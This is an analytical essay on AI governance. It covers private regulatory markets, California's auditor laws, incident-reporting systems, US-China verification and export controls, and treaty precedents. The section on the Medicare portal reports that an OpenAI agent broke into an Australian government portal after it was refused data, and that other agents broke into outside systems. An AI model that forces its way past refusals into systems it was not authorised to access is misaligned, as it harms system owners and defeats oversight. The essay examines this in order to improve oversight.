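The private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency, not on how well they protect the public, which the licence fixes. Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will attract money and engineers to inventing better ways to supervise AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws heavily on their idea, adds that rival private bodies could discover new ways of governing with the help of advanced AI.

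The scheme depends on measuring outcomes. Cars crash often enough for a government to compare one regulator's clients with another's, but catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose a private regulator supervises five AI developers for ten years, and each developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year if the regulator is strict, or 2 per cent if it is lax. The lax regulator would still have a 36 per cent chance of a spotless record, while the strict one would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. The government would therefore learn very little about either regulator from its record, even after a catastrophe.

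In Hadfield and Clark's example for frontier models, a government would try to reduce the risk that models help people make biological weapons by requiring developers to hire licensed "red-teaming" companies, which attack a model to find its weaknesses. Judging these companies would be difficult because nobody has a reliable measure of the danger, so a group of experts would at first judge them against a general principle.

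A government can learn faster how careful private regulators are by planting faults for them to find. If a careful regulator misses one planted fault in ten and a lax one misses four in ten, the government could plant 20 and revoke the licence of any regulator that missed five or more. It would make the right decision about either regulator roughly 95 per cent of the time. Hadfield and Clark suggest a similar test for drones with facial recognition, in which officials would try to break into the software themselves.

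### What California enacted

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Both bills changed a great deal before becoming law.

SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors apply for approval, what qualifies them, and when it will suspend or remove them. An approved auditor may charge the company it assesses market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result. Each year it must send the agency and the Legislature a summary of its methods and report any relevant changes in its funding.

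No developer has to hire one of these auditors. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". A developer that commissions an audit gets a modest legal benefit. If someone later sues it over harm caused by its AI, an audit that met a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

AB 1405 has more force, but it applies to auditors rather than developers. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a public register may sell or carry out audits of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must do the following:

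- They cannot audit their own work, or assign staff who were responsible for the same matter at the client within the past 12 months.
- Individual auditors cannot negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft also barred them from working for the client for a year afterwards.
- They must give the client a signed report that includes what they were unable to examine. The law does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state.
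- If they break the rules, the agency can remove them from the register and refer them to the attorney general.

Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting instead.

The first draft of SB 813 would have let a company defend itself against a claim for injury or property damage by showing that an approved private body had certified its AI, unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier. By June 2026, the bill had changed substantially and proposed a seven-member state commission to write both minimum and advanced standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes the state Chamber of Commerce's objection that no seven people could have the necessary expertise.

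The bill lost the legal defence, the commission and a less noticed clause that was the closest it came to judging verifiers by outcomes. Under that clause, which was in the first draft, the attorney general could withdraw a verifier's approval if a model it had certified caused significant harm.

California will screen auditors, but it neither requires developers to hire them nor sets outcomes that the auditors must achieve, so it has not created a regulatory market. Illinois instead requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The draft federal bill that Obernolte and Trahan published in June would combine the two approaches by requiring large developers to hire licensed verifiers twice a year.

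### Shopping for a lenient verifier

A developer that can choose its verifier may choose the one least likely to fail it. Hadfield and Clark want developers to be able to switch private regulators easily, because otherwise the regulators would not compete, but easy switching also lets developers look for a lenient one.

Credit-rating agencies have a discouraging history. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and since the early 1970s the borrower has usually paid for the grade. In 2006, according to the official inquiry into the American financial crisis, Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. It later downgraded 83 per cent of that year's top-graded securities.

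Poor forecasting could explain much of that, since few people expected house prices to fall so far. A 2011 study by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn provides better evidence on competition. As Fitch grew into a serious rival to Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies gave higher corporate ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default.

Hadfield and Clark can fairly reply that nobody was licensing rating agencies by their results. A 2006 law barred the American securities regulator from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. But a regulator that measured defaults would have seen few until the housing market fell, and then many at once. The record for the worst AI risks could be misleading in the same way.

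Delegation can fail even when a company does not shop around for a certifier, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets approved Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. Two MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acted on readings from a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know this. In a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf, 39 per cent of those who answered reported undue pressure.

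A government that delegates testing therefore still needs to pay for enough experts of its own to check the verifiers and understand their reports. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that running an earlier version of the auditor scheme alone would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

A cheaper protection would be to require AI developers to disclose when they change verifiers. American listed companies must announce a change of financial auditor within four business days and disclose recent disagreements with the old one. Neither California law includes such a rule for AI. Repeating some checks, chosen at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, would make a lenient verifier even less useful to developers.

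### Learning from incidents

Tests cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of. Incidents reveal others, but only if people outside the company hear about them.

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database, which has catalogued more than a thousand incidents since 2020. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the world's news. Researchers can use both to look for patterns, but both rely largely on press reports, so they record a deepfake of a politician much more reliably than a failure inside a company's own tests. The totals also rise when journalists cover AI more, whether or not AI has become more dangerous.

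Laws that require developers to report cases can reveal hidden ones, though a narrow definition of what must be reported can leave out important cases, as California's may. Such laws can also discourage companies from looking for cases. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for past misbehaviour by its models. A company that expected a penalty for everything it found might search less thoroughly.

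### How American aviation does it

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after a misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. The system developed since then has four parts.

1. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, the space agency, which has no power to punish them. It removes identifying details before it shares what it has learned.
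2. The FAA generally will not fine people or suspend their licences for a mistake that they report to NASA within ten days. This immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or people with another violation in the past five years.
3. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. It writes no rules, so it can criticise the FAA's rules freely, and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. The FAA has to answer its recommendations but need not follow them.
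4. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA pool flight data and reports, look for common hazards and agree on remedies.

In the late 1990s, a joint team from industry and government set out to cut the risk of death in American commercial aviation by 80 per cent in ten years. It reported a fall of 83 per cent by 2008. After a crash in February 2009, American passenger airlines went almost sixteen years without another major crash.

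Reporting does not explain all of this improvement. Over the same period, airlines also installed better collision and terrain warnings and replaced older aircraft, and there was no comparison group without the reporting system. Collecting data also doesn't prevent accidents unless someone acts on it. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that the FAA already had records of 85 very close encounters between helicopters and airliners near that airport in just over three years.

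AI developers could copy aviation's protection for people who promptly report honest mistakes. Pooling data would be harder, because a detailed account of what an unreleased model did can reveal how capable it is, while an airline reveals little by describing a near miss.

### A shared catalogue with a single payer

Before 1999, security companies often used different names for the same software flaw, so a customer with two warnings could not tell whether they described one flaw or two. The non-profit MITRE then started a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each publicly disclosed flaw a number. Hundreds of organisations now assign the numbers, and security tools around the world rely on them. The catalogue gave security companies a shared convention, but AI incidents have no numbering system nearly as widely used.

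The American cybersecurity agency CISA pays for the catalogue. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract would run out the next day. CISA extended it by eleven months at the last moment, and later said the problem was contract administration, not a lack of funds. The episode showed that a contract problem at one agency could interrupt a service that defenders around the world depend on. Members of the catalogue's board announced a foundation to find other funding, and the European Union opened its own database the following month.

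In Olson's terms, the United States gained enough from the catalogue to fund it for everyone, but the arrangement depends on its willingness to keep paying. A shared catalogue of AI incidents should therefore have several funders, and other organisations should keep copies so that they could take over running it.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian government body. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, where it read internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of what followed from government emails and text messages.

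| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare, Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 85 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 89 |
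| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the break-in | 93 |

OpenAI sent the email to an address for tip-offs from the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, staff checked this inbox once a day and it tended to attract hoaxes. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it was delayed because it needed to validate and investigate the facts. At a parliamentary hearing in October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned it was better to pass on partial information. He also agreed that the break-in might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

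Better monitoring might have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI noticed. A better reporting channel could have shortened only the 29 days when OpenAI knew and the Australian government did not, and the nine days the news took to pass through the government. For almost all of that time, anyone else who found the weakness could have used it.

Noticing the break-in immediately would also have given OpenAI an early warning. The staff who let a cybersecurity test continue after the alert on 27 June would have known that another agent had broken into an outside system nine days earlier, and they might have stopped the test before it led to the attack on Hugging Face.

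Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. But a duty to report does not guarantee prompt reporting. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia reported to the national privacy regulator over seven years. The agency reported 117 of them 50 or more days after becoming aware of them.

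### The same event in a working system

Suppose that OpenAI again discovers the break-in only on 12 August, but that a reporting system is in place.

1. By 15 August, OpenAI sends a short report to a national incident desk. It includes what the company knows so far and what it is still investigating. The deadline is 72 hours, as in New York's law.
2. The same day, a duty officer calls Services Australia's security team, which takes the portal offline a month earlier than it really did.
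3. Within a week, the desk warns other developers that an agent has forced its way past a website's refusal, without naming the portal or describing the weakness. They search their own records for similar behaviour.
4. Independent investigators examine OpenAI's logs. They publish the cause once Services Australia has repaired or retired the portal.
5. A standards body adds the case to the break-in test, and evaluators run the new version on every frontier developer's models.
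6. The regulator checks that OpenAI has fixed the problem. It can fine the company for reporting late or concealing evidence, but gives it credit for reporting promptly.

Most of these steps need people and agreed contacts more than new technology. Warning the other developers is probably the most valuable step, because OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents by October, and Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems.

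### What coordination costs

A developer might have to report a single incident to California, New York and the European Commission, each with its own definitions and deadlines, while its engineers are still trying to contain the damage. Governments can reduce this burden by accepting one another's forms. SB 813 requires California's agency to accept, where practicable, audits that companies have commissioned to meet similar requirements elsewhere. But some duplication is worth keeping, because if every government relies on the same auditor's report, they will all miss whatever that auditor missed.

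When many bodies are involved, each can also assume that another is dealing with the problem. On 19 September a member of the Australian minister's staff asked whether anyone had told the AI Safety Institute about the Medicare break-in, and learned that nobody had. A working system needs one named body in charge of each step. It also needs to keep developers responsible for their own products, so it matters that an audit in California can count as evidence for a company without deciding the case.

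Finally, sharing sensitive findings makes leaks more likely. An attacker could use an exact account of how an agent broke into a server to repeat the attack. If twelve organisations receive the account and each has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 22 per cent. Most recipients need only a summary, so the full details can stay with the system's owner and the investigators.

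Security researchers usually withhold the details of a flaw until the system's owner has had time to repair it, often 90 days. The deadline prevents the owner from keeping the flaw secret to avoid embarrassment. Three days after Services Australia took the portal offline, its security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the break-in "without mutual agreement". Such a restriction can protect a system that is still vulnerable, but without a deadline, either side could have kept the break-in from the public indefinitely.

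## Collective action between countries

A government can fine its own companies for rushing, but it faces much the same problem with other governments. If A and B in the first two-company table are countries, each still gains by letting its developers rush, and no world government can fine either country. So countries have to create the incentives themselves, through treaties, trade or threats.

A strict national rule can also push development abroad, depending on what it covers. Europe's rules on models sold there apply wherever the models are developed, so a company cannot avoid them by moving its engineers. It could more easily avoid a limit on how fast it may train new models, by training them in a country without one. A large market can therefore influence the safety of products worldwide, but it has much less influence over the pace of research.

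### How many countries have to take part

| Protection | Countries needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable method for making AI systems safe | One | Everyone else can copy it |
| A slower pace at the frontier | The few with developers at or near it, mainly the United States and China | The others are too far behind to take the lead soon |
| Keeping a model that could help kill many people out of the wrong hands | Every country where someone holds such a model | This is a weakest-link good |
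| Warnings about incidents | Two to begin with | Each new member adds what it has learned |

Two countries can reach an agreement more easily than two hundred, but the number of countries able to train advanced models will probably grow as it gets cheaper to train a model of a given ability. An agreement between the United States and China could slow the most advanced work for a while, but it would eventually need more members.

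### "We cannot slow down because China will not"

This is perhaps the most common American objection to slowing down, and it combines several claims.

1. The United States leads China in AI, but not by much.
2. China would keep racing if the United States slowed down.
3. The United States would then lose its lead.
4. Nobody could verify an agreement to slow down together.

The conclusion that the United States must not slow down also assumes that losing the lead would be worse than the risks of racing to keep it.

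Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China is "probably many years behind" in chips, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Both can be right, because a country can train good models on chips that it buys or rents but cannot make. McGuire's view that China is close is therefore roughly right for models, although nobody can compare unreleased ones.

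The evidence on whether China would race is mixed. When American officials raised the danger of runaway AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed it as almost theoretical, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). By November 2026, President Xi Jinping was telling Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that Beijing has also proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack. But Xi gave up nothing by saying this, and a ban on exporting hacking tools would not slow their development in China.

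Chinese officials could make the same argument about the United States. At the November summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's name for AI.) Each government can therefore point to the other as its reason for racing. Their public statements are consistent with both an assurance problem and a strict collective action problem, so they do not show whether either country would slow down if it trusted the other.

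Whether American developers would lose their lead over China by slowing down depends on how much they slow and for how long. If the lead is seven months and China keeps up its pace, a six-week delay by every American developer would use up about a fifth of it. If American developers worked at half speed, the lead would last 14 months. It may last longer than these figures suggest, because followers learn from the leader's publications and products, and would progress more slowly if the leader did. It may also shrink faster if automated AI research lets a country gain much more in a month than it does now.

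The lead also depends on keeping secrets. The American Treasury has sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups for allegedly stealing trade secrets. China's commerce ministry says the charge has no factual basis, according to the Taiwanese news report *美政府示警大陸投資風險* (UDN). If theft matters as much as American officials believe, a pause spent improving security could protect the lead more than another month of rapid development.

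The argument is strong against an American halt with no end date, but much weaker against audits, incident reports and safety tests. These take weeks at most, so Chinese developers cannot use the delay to gain seven months.

### Could anyone check an agreement?

Some promises are almost impossible for outsiders to verify. Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that a human should be involved in any major military operation. No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A foreign observer who sees a missile launch can hardly tell whether an officer or a program ordered it.

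The most familiar model for checking dangerous technology is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Countries that have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the agency, whose inspectors count it, compare the count with the records, seal containers and install cameras. If plutonium goes missing, the count should no longer match the records.

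The inspection system has had serious failures. Inspectors concentrated on declared sites and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, which came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then developed a stronger agreement, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty the next year, and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors can warn other countries about cheating, but those countries still have to decide how to respond.

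Advanced chips resemble nuclear material in some ways. They are scarce, few factories can make them, and training a frontier model takes many of them. A training run of 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold in California's law, would need about 290,000 chips if it lasted 100 days and each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw about 400 megawatts, as much as more than 300,000 American homes. A country would struggle to hide a site of that size from satellites.

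| What an agreement might limit | How others could check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Large computing sites | Satellite images, power lines and cooling equipment | What the chips are doing |
| The number of chips | Sales records, serial numbers and inspections | Smuggled chips and undeclared stocks |
| Large training runs | Inspectors who examine logs and rerun samples of the work | Runs split among many small sites |
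| Use of unreleased models for research | Evaluators inside the developer | Almost everything, if they have no access |
| Better algorithms and stolen weights | Mostly spies and whistleblowers | Almost everything |

Chips are harder to police than plutonium because the same chip can run a harmless chatbot or train a dangerous model. Model weights are harder still, because a thief can copy them without anything going missing from the owner's inventory.

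Small sites also become more useful over time. In 100 days, a hidden site with 29,000 chips could do only a tenth of the training run in the example. But if better algorithms halve the computing needed each year, then after a little more than three years the site could train an equally capable model in 100 days. A limit on computing would therefore have to fall each year, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites.

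Amodei proposes a waiting period before a new model may help to build the next one. This would be harder to verify between countries than a limit on large training runs, because satellite images can't show what a model is working on. Each country would have to give evaluators from the other country, or neutral ones, access to its leading developers. Hardware that proves how a company used its chips without revealing its secrets could help, but nobody has yet shown that it would withstand a determined government's attempts to defeat it.

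An agreement on frontier AI would also face a political obstacle that the IAEA mostly avoids. It would have to apply to the United States and China first, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers to accept the same inspections as everyone else. The United States and China have accepted intrusive inspections in some other arms agreements, so this is not impossible, but the fourth claim in the argument about China remains its strongest. Verification looks feasible for very large training runs but doubtful for most other things.

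### Do export controls buy time or destroy trust?

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Supporters of the controls think that if Chinese developers cannot get enough chips, American developers can spend longer on safety without losing their lead. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

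Some evidence suggests that the controls work. Gulf News reports that the latest restrictions have slowed the development of some Chinese models. In November the Commerce Department tried to close a loophole that let Chinese companies rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres. But smugglers have found other routes. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing in December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips.

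The time gained from the controls makes people safer only if someone uses it to proceed more cautiously. Bessent describes the American lead mainly as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, which is a reason to stay ahead but not necessarily to slow down.

Critics think the controls make cooperation harder. At the 2024 talks in Switzerland, the Chinese side quickly turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". In their view, an agreement to slow down while China is behind and short of chips could make the American lead permanent. On 1 December 2026, China's commerce ministry listed the new limits on chips and rented computing among American measures that it said departed from the two leaders' consensus.

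Events in November count against the strongest version of this criticism. The Commerce Department tightened the controls on 16 November, and three days later Trump and Xi still reached their understanding on military AI. The controls have not prevented modest, unverified agreements, but they would probably be a bigger obstacle to inspections. Inspectors who counted China's chips would learn what American officials need to know to make the controls more effective, so China would have good reason to keep them out.

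The controls may also make later inspections harder by encouraging China to build its own supply chain. Alibaba says it is training its next flagship model on chips it designed itself, and DeepSeek is reportedly using chips from Huawei, another Chinese company. Foreign governments can learn much less from a Chinese chip company's sales records than from an American one's. If the United States expects to negotiate a limit on computing, it has reason to do so while it can still count many of the chips. It could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, though that would give up part of the protection that the controls' supporters value most.

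### Joint tests and shared evidence

The most practical cooperation so far is among AI safety institutes. Nine countries and the European Union started an international network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

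The network's joint tests were mainly attempts to find out whether institutes in different countries could test models in the same way.

- **November 2024.** Members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on its performance in several languages, and on whether it made up facts that were not in a text it had been given. They found that small differences in method could change the results.
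- **Early 2025.** Members tested two models in ten languages, including Malay, Farsi and Kiswahili, using prompts about crime, privacy and other harms. The models' safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. Automated graders made enough mistakes that people had to check their work.
- **July 2025.** Members tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. They concentrated on problems of method, such as how an agent's settings affected its score.

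A national institute could easily miss that a safeguard works in English but fails in Malay, a failure that matters to millions of people. But the tests did not decide whether anyone could release a model, and the network has no power to enforce its findings. Its members' funding is also very unequal. According to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), the American member gets about $10 million a year, an eighth as much as its British counterpart. The Trump administration has renamed the American member the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

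Governments also share assessments of the evidence. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio agreed to lead a report on the state of the science. The first full *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts. It summarises what researchers know about AI's abilities, risks and safeguards, and deliberately recommends no policies. The United States withheld its support from the second edition. A shared account of the facts can help governments negotiate, but governments that accept it can still race each other to develop AI.

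The United Nations General Assembly created a similar body in August 2025, a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. The panel reviews evidence for a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Unlike the network of institutes, the Dialogue is open to every member state, but it cannot make rules.

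### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first high-level talks on AI's dangers in 2023, and a year later agreed to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

In September, Chinese vice premier He Lifeng and Bessent chaired a new AI dialogue, which Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes as part of the two countries' trade talks. On 25 September the White House announced that the two countries would also set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The governments could not agree on what to call these incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, and the American one uses "SI incidents" while the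 Chinese one uses "AI incidents".

The channel was still mostly a plan in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not specify who would staff it, which incidents would count, or what should happen after a warning. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. American developers' main reporting duties are to states such as California, whose emergency office does not run the channel to Beijing.

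Suppose the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June had entered a Chinese hospital's computers instead. If OpenAI had again taken 84 days to report it, American officials would have had nothing to send through the channel until then. Chinese investigators who found the break-in themselves might have taken it for a deliberate attack.

Bessent also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that they had confirmed the next round for 27 November. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced results. Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days, for the fourth time in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

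### Britain's proposed pact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an agreement among the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to keep AI under human control. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives four principles for the agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact.

1. People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
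2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham was responding to a letter from the UK AI Security Institute. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

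The Compact is still a proposal, with no signatories or inspectors. Burnham hopes to conclude it at a summit in November 2027, though he admits that the world cannot wait that long to act. The institute has promised to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Those standards will matter more than the principles, because two governments can both support "human control" and disagree about whether a particular system is under it. The Compact would cover most frontier developers only if the United States signed, but Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

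### What the Montreal Protocol did differently

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a treaty that worked. It phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals, and in some products containing them, with countries that stayed out. Suppose a country saves 3 units by staying out but loses 0.1 units for each member that stops trading with it. With 20 members it loses 2 units and stays out, while with 40 it loses 4 and joins. The trade measures turned a collective action problem into something closer to an assurance problem, in which each country wanted to join once enough others had. Poorer countries also got about ten extra years to comply, and from the early 1990s a fund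 paid many of their costs.

Something similar could work for AI, because the supply of advanced chips depends on very few companies. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Members of an AI agreement could sell chips only to countries that followed its safety rules. This could persuade a country that wants a large data centre but has no chip industry.

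The threat of losing access to the best American chips would be much less persuasive for China, because the United States already denies China those chips whether or not China behaves cautiously. The United States could promise to sell China more chips if it joined, but that conflicts with maintaining export controls.

The ozone treaty had two other advantages. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, so people could still have refrigerators, whereas a country that slows development of its most advanced AI gives up some of the benefits for a time. And although no instrument can detect a secret training run from abroad, scientists could check compliance with the ozone treaty by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned chemical, and later traced much of it to eastern China. The emissions then fell.

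### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries have no frontier developer and little influence over those that do, but their people still bear the risks. Australian regulators had not approved the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal, and they could not have stopped the training exercise it was part of.

These countries complain that others make the rules without them. A United Nations advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries had joined none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance, while seven countries had joined all of them. The Manchester Compact could repeat the pattern, because most countries are outside the G20. China has tried to appeal to the countries left out. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai and warned against AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

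Small meetings are faster, and the countries that host the leading developers can do most to prevent a disaster, so it makes sense to negotiate a limit on training runs in a small group. Incident warnings should be shared more widely, because a country can use a warning about an agent that breaks into websites even if it couldn't build such an agent. Poorer countries also need money and expertise to act on what they learn, so the ozone fund is a useful precedent. Burnham has offered other governments the help of Britain's AI Security Institute. This could let them test a model in their own languages before their hospitals and ministries rely on it.
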